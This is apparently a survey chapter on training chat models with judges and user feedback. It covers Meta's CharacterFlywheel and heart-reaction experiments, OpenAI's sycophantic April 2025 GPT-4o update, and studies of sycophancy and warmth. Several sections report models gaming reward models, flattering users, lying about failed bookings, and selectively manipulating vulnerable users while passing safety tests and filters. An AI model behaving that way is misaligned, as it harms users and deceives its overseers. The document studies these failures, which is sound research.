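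Outside judges can reveal such damage, but only if they differ enough from the judge used in training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a model for medical consultations on the sum of its scores for separate criteria raised the reward but made the answers worse. Without seeing the criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers in about two-thirds of pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in nearly all. A judge from the same family as the training judge showed a smaller decline in quality. But in general dialogue, both outside judges preferred the trained model, so adding up scores doesn't always do harm.

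Judge models can agree on the direction of a change but differ widely on its size. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* proposes a reward that scores cognitive, affective and proactive empathy and changes their weights at each turn. On EMPA, which is built around the same three dimensions, the best model trained this way beat the strongest earlier method by 55 points when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge, 44 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 13 with GPT-5.5.

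## Social chat in production: Meta's CharacterFlywheel

Language models, simulated users or small panels of people judged most of the systems described so far. A company with millions of users can run a stricter test by giving a new model to a random group of them and comparing their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. Meta did this repeatedly with the models behind its AI characters, which people create, share and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of these models, all fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Seven came before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

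CharacterFlywheel aimed for engagement, meaning how often and how much people chat, rather than empathy. Its tests can therefore show whether a judge's scores predict what real users do, which the Echo-N1 and RLVER experiments did not test, but they can't show that more chatting means better conversation.

### One development cycle

Each cycle starts with conversations between users and the current model. Filters remove private and unsafe material, and a program discards messages that closely resemble others. Quotas then balance the sample. For example, at least 10% must be opening turns, and no character can supply more than 3%.

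Annotators read the character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and choose the more engaging reply. They also flag needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrite some poor replies. Some annotators work from recorded conversations, while others chat with the character and judge its replies turn by turn.

Meta trains reward models on these choices and uses them for rejection sampling and reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, a model writes several replies to a user's message, the reward model scores them, and the best one becomes a training example if its score is high enough. Meta fine-tunes Llama on these examples, mixed with general, safety and image-generation data, and makes small corrections using pairs of better and worse replies. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores the policy's own replies. As with Echo-N1, the conversation history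 is fixed and only the next reply is scored.

After offline tests, the new model typically gets about 10% of the traffic for a week, while the current model gets another 10% for comparison. If Meta releases the new model, its conversations supply the data for the next cycle.

Nie and colleagues compare training the model to climbing a hill of unknown shape. They cannot calculate how a small change in the model's weights would change the number of messages people send, so they use a reward model as a map, drawn from comparisons near the current position. The map becomes less reliable further away, so the team changes the model in small steps and updates the reward model each time.

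### Learning from annotators

Meta based the main reward on annotators' choices because users' behaviour remained noisy even after heavy filtering, and because it could control the quality and mix of the annotated data. The team trained two preference models on this data, one pointwise and one pairwise, both starting from Llama 3.1 70B. The pointwise model supplied the scores for reinforcement learning. The team used both in evaluation, measuring how often each ranked the new chat model's reply above the old one's.

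Annotators often disagreed about which reply was more engaging. In one experiment, three annotators labeled every pair. The best pointwise judge matched a randomly chosen annotator's label 60.2% of the time, compared with 59.0% for a judge without this training. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, the figures were 71.0% and 66.8%. Testing only against single labels would therefore have hidden most of the improvement. For training, though, single labels worked about as well as unanimous ones, presumably because random disagreements cancel out over many examples.

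A bigger problem is that the judges quickly went out of date. The table compares a pointwise judge trained on data up to September 2024 with one trained on data up to December.

| Comparisons collected by | September judge, recorded chats | September judge, live chats | December judge, recorded chats | December judge, live chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 60.8% | 74.2% | 64.4% |
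| 18 October | 57.2% | 50.3% | 73.5% | 63.1% |
| 18 November | 55.8% | 50.0% | 75.4% | 64.8% |
| 29 December | 57.5% | 51.3% | 74.2% | 66.9% |

On later live chats, the September judge was no better than chance. Even a judge trained on data up to November was only 61.9% accurate on December's recorded chats and 54.6% accurate on December's live chats. As with Echo-N1's empathy judge, accuracy on unfamiliar replies better predicts how the judge performs in training, though even a weak judge can help if its errors are mostly random.

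Fresh conversations also helped in reinforcement learning. The team trained the same model twice, once on conversations from the latest version and once on conversations from earlier ones. In a test on users, the model trained on the latest conversations had 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher engagement breadth. Switching to GRPO from online DPO, which learns from the better and worse of the policy's own replies, increased breadth by 1.52%.

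### Predicting what users will do

Meta also trained classifiers, mostly with 8 billion parameters, on user behavior to predict whether a user would follow a reply by sending another message within 10 minutes, reacting with a heart ("love"), giving a thumbs up or thumbs down, or writing feedback. Only the "continue" and "thumbs up" predictions proved consistent enough to keep, and they largely agreed with the preference model. Meta used these two only as additional scores for ranking replies in rejection sampling. This limits the damage from a flawed prediction, because rejection sampling can only choose among replies that a model has already written.

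Nie and colleagues found four biases. Users tend to give a thumbs up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the classifier favours long answers over questions. They also tend to give one at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the classifier favours flattery, a problem OpenAI had already had with ChatGPT. Reaction rates differ between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a classifier can predict reactions well by recognising the type without assessing the reply. It can also score the latest reply too highly because the user was already in a good mood in earlier turns.

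The first two biases, toward long answers and flattery, seem the most dangerous in training because they can favor one reply over another within a GRPO group. The type of conversation and the user's earlier mood are the same for every reply in the group, so their effects mostly cancel out.

### Keeping style out of the reward

To stop the judges from learning superficial preferences, the team filtered out comparisons in which the replies differed too much in length or number of emojis. It also tracked a changing list of stylistic habits, such as opening with "I feel like". If a habit was much more common in preferred replies than in rejected ones, or suddenly spread after a stage of training, the team could correct the data before further training reinforced the habit.

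The judge's average score did not reliably identify the messages on which the policy needed more practice. Long conversations received lower scores whatever the quality of the replies, and choosing the lowest-scoring messages would have made role-play and romantic chats four times as common as they should have been. The team instead chose messages for which the policy's replies received widely different scores. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that a policy learns faster when its rewards vary more.

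Hiding a feature from the judge did not stop it from spreading. In one experiment, the researchers removed all emojis from the text the judge read, yet the average number per reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. They conclude that the policy copies the style of earlier turns, and they now clean the conversation histories too. Copying explains why the policy uses emojis, but less easily why it used more of them as training went on. Another possible explanation follows from the covariance rule. If excited wording scores well and usually comes with emojis, rewarding the wording will also increase emoji use.

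Some failures came from gaps in the reward model's training data. The reward model preferred English replies even when the user wrote in Hindi, and the policy often answered in English. After the team added comparisons to correct this, along with other training examples, language mismatches fell from 75% to 1.5% on a difficult test set.

The KL penalty was looser than usual because it measured drift from a moving average of the starting model and later checkpoints. This limited how fast the policy changed more than how far it could eventually move. Even so, replies did not grow longer as they had with WorldPM, averaging 68 tokens in version 8 and 45 in version 15.

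### Results with real users

Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement during each seven-day test. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user was active. Depth is the average activity, apparently the number of messages sent, among users who were active at least once.

Suppose one user sends 60 messages over all seven days, another sends 10 over two days, and two others never open the app. Breadth is 9 active days out of a possible 28, or 32%, and depth is 35 messages per active user. If the second user also stops opening the app, breadth falls to 25% but depth rises to 60. A release that drove casual users away could therefore look like an improvement in depth.

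The next table shows the eight public releases. The win rates are from the pointwise judge and compare each new model with the previous one, on users' conversations and on conversations from internal testing.

| Version | Win rate, users' chats | Win rate, internal chats | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% (n.s.) | +3.5% (n.s.) |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% (n.s.) |
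| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.1% (n.s.) | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% (n.s.) | +5.0% |

(n.s. = not statistically significant)

Six of the eight releases improved both breadth and depth, and in four of those both gains were statistically significant. Nie and colleagues say seven releases improved both, but version 8's breadth fell slightly. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different releases. Both measures rose clearly in versions 11, 13 and 14, so a loss of casual users is unlikely to explain the large increases in depth.

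Better replies may not explain all the gains, however. Version 9 introduced image generation, which the paper credits with a 1.7% increase in breadth, all of that release's gain. Version 10 began sending images without being asked, which the paper calls the main driver of that version's engagement.

The judge's win rate was a poor guide to how much a release improved. Version 10 had a higher win rate than version 13 but only a fifth of version 13's gain in depth. Across all eight releases, the win rate on users' chats correlates at about 0.5 with the change in breadth and 0.1 with the change in depth. Without version 12, the correlations rise to about 0.85 and 0.55. This pattern is consistent with a judge that is useful up to a point and misleading beyond it, but eight releases are far too few to establish that.

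Before the launch, Meta also had people compare each version with the one before. They preferred the newer version between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time, while the judge preferred it between 53.6% and 57.6%. Part of this gap may be harmless, since inconsistent human choices pull a win rate towards 50%. When people compared the models with GPT-4o, the win rate rose from 38.5% for version 2 to 46.2% for version 7. The paper reports no human comparisons of this kind for the public releases, so the evidence that those releases improved comes from engagement and automated judges.

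The paper's headline gain in instruction following, from 59.2% to 84.8%, was between versions 2 and 7 on IFEval, a public test of whether a model obeys checkable instructions. The original Llama model scored 87.5%, so most of the gain recovered an ability that early fine-tuning had damaged. Following a character's description is more relevant to these products. A language-model judge found that 26.6% of version 2's replies violated the description, compared with 5.8% of version 8's, though on a broader set of conversations the rate fell only from about 27% to 16%. Some other abilities declined. On a basic coding test, version 7 scored 66.6%, compared with 86.0% for the original Llama.

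### Why version 12 failed

Version 12 was the biggest improvement as measured by win rate on users' chats, but in the live test, breadth did not change and depth fell. Without the live test, Meta could reasonably have called version 12 the best model it had made.

Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to over-optimisation. In their account, the policy had adapted too closely to the kind of user conversations the judge was trained on, and began producing replies that the judge could not score reliably. They also mention excessive emojis, but this explanation is doubtful because, by their own figures, fewer of version 12's replies contained emojis (16.7%) than version 10's (20.2%).

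The pairwise judge also missed the problem, preferring version 12 to its predecessor 66.8% of the time. The two judges process replies differently, but they started from the same language model and were trained on the same annotators' choices, so they probably shared many errors. The predictions of users' behaviour seem to have given no warning either, because the "continue" and "thumbs up" scores trended upwards from version 7 to version 12. The researchers cite version 12's failure as one reason for keeping these predictions out of reinforcement learning. That suggests version 12 may have been trained on them directly, though the paper doesn't say so.

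Afterwards, the team set a limit of 65% on the judge's win rate, with 60% as the ideal. The paper says that later versions kept to this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on users' chats and had the largest gain in breadth of any release. A strict limit would have blocked both version 14 and version 11, another of the most successful versions, which had also exceeded 65%.

The gap between the two win rates looks like a better warning. It was 27 points for version 12, about 11 for version 14 and less than 6 for every other release. (The paper describes the win rates in one place as measured on two sets of conversations, and in another as the verdicts of judges trained on different sets.) But one failure isn't enough to establish how large a gap is too large. A policy might also improve its score on both sets by exploiting the same weakness, which would produce no gap.

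### Training on "love" reactions

Another Meta team did use predicted reactions as a reward in reinforcement learning, for the company's general assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter classifier to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. Users give hearts to only about 1 in 1,000 messages, so the researchers built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts.

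They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. The classifier's average score also predicted the actual change in hearts well, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions of the assistant. None of those versions had been trained directly on the classifier, so the result shows that it could rank ordinary updates, but not that it would stay accurate if a model were optimised against it.

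For that test, Han and colleagues trained three models that differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Two other reward models, for helpfulness and safety, had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Each of the three trained models then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Predicted score | Change in actual hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
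|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0221 | – | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 0.0260 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.0293 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Replies became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed.

The models had also learned to end conversations. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive one. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and the high-scoring reply said it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye in every turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. Both trained models ended about half as many replies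 with a follow-up question, which is a loss for someone who wants to talk about a problem.

The extra goodbyes probably account for little of the increase in hearts. If each goodbye were twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart, they would explain about 7% of the increase for the most heavily optimised model. The warmer tone seems to account for most of the increase.

Unlike in the WorldPM runs, the classifier still predicted roughly what it was built to predict. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% in the two trained models, and actual hearts rose by matching amounts, within the margins of error. The problem was that a heart is an incomplete measure of a good conversation, which a more accurate classifier would not fix.

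The helpfulness score fell at both weights, and the rate of safety violations rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both trained models, although Han and colleagues say in their summary that the models maintained helpfulness and safety. They describe the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%, but percentages mean little on a scale without a natural zero. The most heavily optimised model's score fell by 0.25 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means that annotators would prefer its reply to the original model's about 44% of the time. The researchers suggest rewarding hearts only when a reply also scores high on helpfulness, but have not tested this.

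### What engagement leaves out

Rewarding hearts favours replies that end the conversation, while rewarding the "continue" signal favours replies that prolong it, and people can have bad reasons for staying. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports an experiment in which 1,161 people chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. They sent an average of 0.23 further messages when the companion replied with a polite farewell, and 3.6 when it replied, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing".

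Guilt-inducing and controlling replies also kept people chatting. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger contributed to the number of messages in all the manipulative conditions, but enjoyment did not explain why people kept chatting. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of people said again that they were leaving. A classifier trained to predict another message within 10 minutes would label nearly all of these replies as successes.

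De Freitas and colleagues also found such tactics in 37% of replies to goodbyes on five popular companion apps. The sample didn't include Meta's characters, and Nie and colleagues don't report whether they looked for this behaviour.

Engagement is still useful evidence because users are free to leave, and a policy that has learned to exploit a language-model judge scores no better in the live test unless people come back. Breadth is probably the better of the two measures, because returning on another day is a more deliberate choice than sending another message, which might only be a complaint or correction.

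But seven days is a short time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied four weeks of conversations with Llama 3.1 70B, the model Meta's characters started from. They adjusted its internal activations to make versions that sought a personal relationship with the user to different degrees, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for short conversations every weekday.

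In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. A one-week test would have covered only the first five sessions and overstated the lasting appeal. The participants followed a set schedule, so the study measured their opinions rather than how much they would have chosen to chat.

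A longer engagement test would not fully solve this. Over the month, people became sadder about ending their conversations, particularly with the relationship-seeking versions, even as they found those versions less engaging. Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as increasingly attached to the AI while liking it less. Such people might well keep returning, and their visits would count as a success. After four weeks, the relationship-seeking versions had no measurable effect on emotional or social health.

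Nie and colleagues list wellbeing among the purposes of Meta's characters, but they don't report any measure of it. They also report how often the models refuse needlessly, but not how often they give harmful replies. Measuring wellbeing at scale is feasible. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users about their wellbeing for *The Rise of AI Companions*, and collected real chats from 237 of them. Meta already assigns users to models at random, so it could keep some users on an older version for several months while others use newer ones, and ask both groups how lonely they feel and whether they are glad of the time they spent.

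## Optimising for users' approval: ChatGPT's April 2025 update and related experiments

For its AI characters, Meta used predictions of users' thumbs-ups only to choose among replies that a model had already written. OpenAI went further in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It made users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings part of the reward for reinforcement learning. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI found that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

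One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. A judge that scored replies only on whether the user felt supported might have rated this one highly.

### How the reward changed

OpenAI explained the failure on 29 April in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and in more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It trains its chat models with several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, helpfulness, safety and replies that users like. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. These included changes to memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

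OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI gave no weights, but an invented example shows how a change in weighting can favour flattery even if neither reward model becomes less accurate. In this example, the primary reward scores a flattering reply 1 point below a candid one, while the thumbs reward scores it 2 points above. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight and the thumbs reward 10%, the flattering reply scores 0.7 points lower overall, but with a 60% to 40% split it scores 0.2 points higher.

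The incident suggests, but does not prove, that training on thumbs-ups causes sycophancy, though people often cite it as proof. OpenAI said user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and it described no training run that left out the new reward and kept the rest of the update. It also thought memory had made the effects worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy in general.

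OpenAI still considers the signal useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people can give one for good advice or for being told they were right. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks including thumbs-up data at all is risky, because we don't understand all the ways it can go wrong.

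### Why the tests didn't stop the release

Before a release, OpenAI runs offline evaluations on fixed datasets, has experts chat with the model, checks its safety and then gives it to a small share of users in an A/B test. The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, including most of those on behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model.

The A/B test was a poor check on this change. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two replies, and how much people use the model. The update had trained the model to earn more thumbs-ups, so a good result on that measure showed that the training had worked but was weak evidence that the replies had improved. Echo-N1's evaluation had the same problem, except that Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than users, both helped to train the model and graded it.

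Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process. It was researching emotional reliance and models that mirror their users, but hadn't made that work part of the process. Its safety checks mostly covered malicious use of the model and high-stakes topics such as suicide.

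OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few experts' vague unease against favourable numbers from users, and it relied on the numbers. It later called this "the wrong call". The case is useful because I think most companies would have made the same decision, as a developer that trusts data over hunches has no obvious reason to decide differently.

### The rollback and the promised changes

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made it clear that something was wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT is given before every conversation, and expected the change to reduce much of the harm quickly. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

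In its first account, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised training and system prompts that steer the model away from sycophancy, and a choice of default personalities. In its second account, it promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to release some updates first to volunteers who wanted to give direct feedback.

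Most of these promises concern how OpenAI decides whether to release a model. That decision is probably easier to fix than the reward, because a test only has to detect sycophancy, while a reward has to stay reliable as the policy is trained to increase it. OpenAI did not promise to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. Letting users choose a personality may not help much if the people most drawn to a flattering one are those it serves worst.

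### Training on simulated thumbs

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed in simulation that such training could go much worse. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies.

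In each round, the researchers took the conversations that had pleased or displeased the simulated users most and labelled them thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They then updated the policy with KTO, a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and so doesn't need pairs of replies to the same message. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving, in four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What pleased the simulated user | What the policy learned |
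|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | Making the choice and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the starting model had shown almost none of it outside the advice conversations. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

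This is not very surprising, because the researchers had built users who approved of harm. They concede that the advice scenario is unrealistic. In a more informative experiment, they made only some of the users in the therapy-like conversations easy to exploit. These users' background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and they positively rated encouragement they should have disliked. The other users were independent and rated sensibly.

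Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and to behave well with everyone else. This also happened when the descriptions did not call the exploitable users gullible. An average over all users would barely change as a result. If every conversation with exploitable users were harmful, a developer who read 100 random conversations would find two harmful ones on average, and none about 13% of the time.

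Williams and colleagues point out that a policy usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. When the feedback comes from users themselves, the conversation reveals who will be judging, and the policy can learn tricks that work on particular users. A judge like Echo-N1's, which scores replies against a profile of the user, carries a similar risk. If it gives higher scores to unconditional agreement when the profile describes a dependent user, the policy can learn to agree unconditionally with those users in particular.

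### Safeguards that fell short

The researchers first mixed standard safety data into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. It did improve the model's scores on public safety tests, which made the model look safer than it was.

They also used GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried a general prompt, a list of principles, a five-point scale of harm, and using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often helped, but no version clearly worked best. In the therapy-like and political conversations, the filter removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed. In the booking conversations, the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and started casting doubt on the trip instead, for example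 by mentioning the weather at the destination. Users might never suspect this tactic, though they would eventually have discovered the lie.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and the model that targeted 2% of users scored the same as the starting model. Reading the model's reasoning was not a reliable check either. When the researchers asked it to write out its thoughts before replying, which it had never done during training, it almost always justified the harmful reply as being for the user's own good.

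Williams and colleagues ran no experiment with real users, which would have been costly and raised ethical problems. Meta's training on predicted hearts and the ChatGPT update later provided evidence from real users, and the effects were milder. Neither result refutes the finding about targeting, because averages hide behaviour that appears only with certain users, and OpenAI mentioned no check for such behaviour.

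### How often models take the user's side

Designers decide what simulated users approve of, so it takes experiments with real people to find out whether people approve of replies that serve them badly. The best so far are by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They studied what they call social sycophancy, which is affirming the user's actions, outlook or self-image, even without agreeing with any particular statement. For example, if someone says "I think I did something wrong", the reply "You did what's right for you" flatters them even though it contradicts them.

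In one of their cases, reported by The Decoder, someone asked whether it had been all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human answer on Reddit was that visitors are expected to take their rubbish home when a park has no bins. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park had no bins.

The researchers measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or proposed:

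endorsement rate = replies that endorse / (replies that endorse + replies that reject)

On 3,027 general requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The models' rate was 48% higher on average, which seems to mean percentage points and would put it at about 87%. The formula leaves out neutral replies and those that endorse only by implication, so for a typical model it covers only 885 replies, a minority of the total. The researchers also counted the excluded replies in various ways and report that models still endorsed the action more often than people did.

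They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the verdict was yes. The models sided with the poster 51% of the time. But they had to answer with one of two labels (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint), so random guessing would have given about 50%. Without posts in which the verdict favoured the poster, we can't tell whether the models were lenient or just bad at the task. The models endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful actions, such as deceiving someone or forging a signature.

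The tests ran from March to August 2025, so they are not direct evidence about the models of late 2026. They included GPT-5, which OpenAI released about three months after its promises. According to The Decoder, even the least sycophantic of the 11 models endorsed users far more often than people did, so OpenAI had not brought GPT-5 down to the human rate, though it may have been an improvement on GPT-4o.

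### What the endorsement did to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised the poster's actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and another to treat them as unjustified.

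The table shows the estimated effect of an endorsing reply compared with a critical one, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
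| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants who read endorsement were surer of themselves and less inclined to apologise or change their behaviour, and they rated the reply more highly. In messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read endorsement. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not measurably weaken its effect on their judgment.

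It is unclear whether the endorsing replies served people worse in the live chats, which had no outside verdict that the participant was wrong, as the imagined conflicts did for the poster. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous situations, so some participants may have been in the right. The critical model would have pressed those people to apologise when they had done nothing wrong, and their lower ratings of it would have been fair.

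The study also compared only two extremes. A tactful reply that took no side might have scored as well as endorsement, but the researchers didn't test one, partly because people often read neutral replies as agreement. A letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, credits the study with establishing a causal link between developers' alignment strategies and users' behaviour. The experiments support the narrower claim that endorsement changes people's judgment. They don't show which kind of training produces endorsement, because both live-chat models were GPT-4o, with different instructions rather than different training.

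### A faithful judge would learn the same preference

If people give higher marks to replies that endorse their mistakes, the error is already in the preference labels, and a reward model that predicts those labels perfectly will reproduce it. This differs from the problem with WorldPM, whose reward for length was an inaccurate prediction of what people wanted.

The live-chat results give a rough idea of the size of the effect. Their margin of error implies that quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings were roughly normal, a randomly chosen rating of the endorsing model would beat one of the critical model about 59% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to choices in that proportion would put endorsement ahead by about 0.36 points, and training with β at 0.1 could then multiply the odds of endorsement by nearly 40. (Participants each rated only one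 model, so real side-by-side choices might differ.)

Collecting more comparisons or training a larger judge would not correct this error, because both would only measure or predict the same preference more accurately. The separate "gold" judge that Gao and colleagues used to detect over-optimisation would not reveal the error either if it had learned from the same kind of labels, because its score would keep rising. Tracking whether users return may not help, since Cheng and colleagues found that endorsement made people more willing to come back.

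A label depends on whose point of view the rater takes. Participants in the first two experiments had no stake in the conflict, but they put themselves in the poster's place and preferred endorsement. PERM's reception score comes from a language model prompted to take much the same perspective, while its bystander score is closer to the Reddit readers' view. This is one reason to keep an outside view in the reward, although a bystander can also miss what the user needs.

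Shapira and colleagues suspected that the bias would be strongest when people rate replies to their own messages. In these experiments, the preference for endorsement was weaker when people discussed their own conflicts (0.46) than when they imagined someone else's (0.64 and 0.90), which doesn't support that idea. But the procedures differed in too many other ways to settle the question.

A better label would need information that the user lacks when giving a thumbs-up. Developers could ask people a few weeks later how the conflict turned out, or show raters the other person's account before they choose. Both methods would cost far more than collecting a thumbs-up, and both would be imperfect, since someone who has lost a friend over a quarrel may still feel vindicated.

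### What warmth costs in accuracy

Sycophancy can also increase when nobody optimises for approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations with 3,667 replies and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its meaning. They then fine-tuned five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. To check that the models had become warmer, they used human ratings and a measure of whether text sounds more like a friend's words than a stranger's.

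They tested the models before and after on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across these tasks. Warmth training raised the rate on all four, by between 4.9 and 8.6 percentage points. The researchers then added sentences to the questions, such as an expression of sadness or a wrong answer that the user believed:

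| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| The question and any emotion | 8.9 points |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and deference to the model | 5.2 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The last rows are the most worrying for a companion, because people who want comfort are often sad and sometimes mistaken. In the researchers' example, a user who feels low says they think the Earth is flat. The warm model sympathises and agrees, while the original model politely corrects them.

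These averages are smaller than the headline figures. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which must describe particular models and kinds of message. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) described this as "up to 30% less accurate". The average effect on an ordinary question was about a quarter of that.

Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the examples, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and neutral. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates from 3 points higher to 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions. The published version is stronger on this point than the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*,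 which included this control for only two models. The warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect of warmth training only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The control makes it likely that something about the warm style was responsible, but it doesn't show that kindness was. Ibrahim and colleagues counted validating language as part of warmth, along with empathy, informality and words such as "we". Examples full of validation may well teach a model to validate false beliefs too. An affectionate style without validation might reduce accuracy less, but the experiment didn't test one.

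Cheng and colleagues' first experiment gives some reason to think that a reply can be warm without agreeing with the user. It included warm and machine-like versions of both the endorsing and the critical replies, and tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Warm critical replies therefore left people's judgment about as sound as machine-like ones did, though training a model to write them reliably is a separate problem.

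### From fine-tuning to rewards

The warm models learned by imitating examples, with no reward model and no penalty for wrong answers. The results therefore don't show that a judge of empathy prefers false replies, or that reinforcement learning against such a judge would raise errors by 7 points. A reward that also checked facts might prevent the added errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. They consider it an open question whether either method would preserve both qualities.

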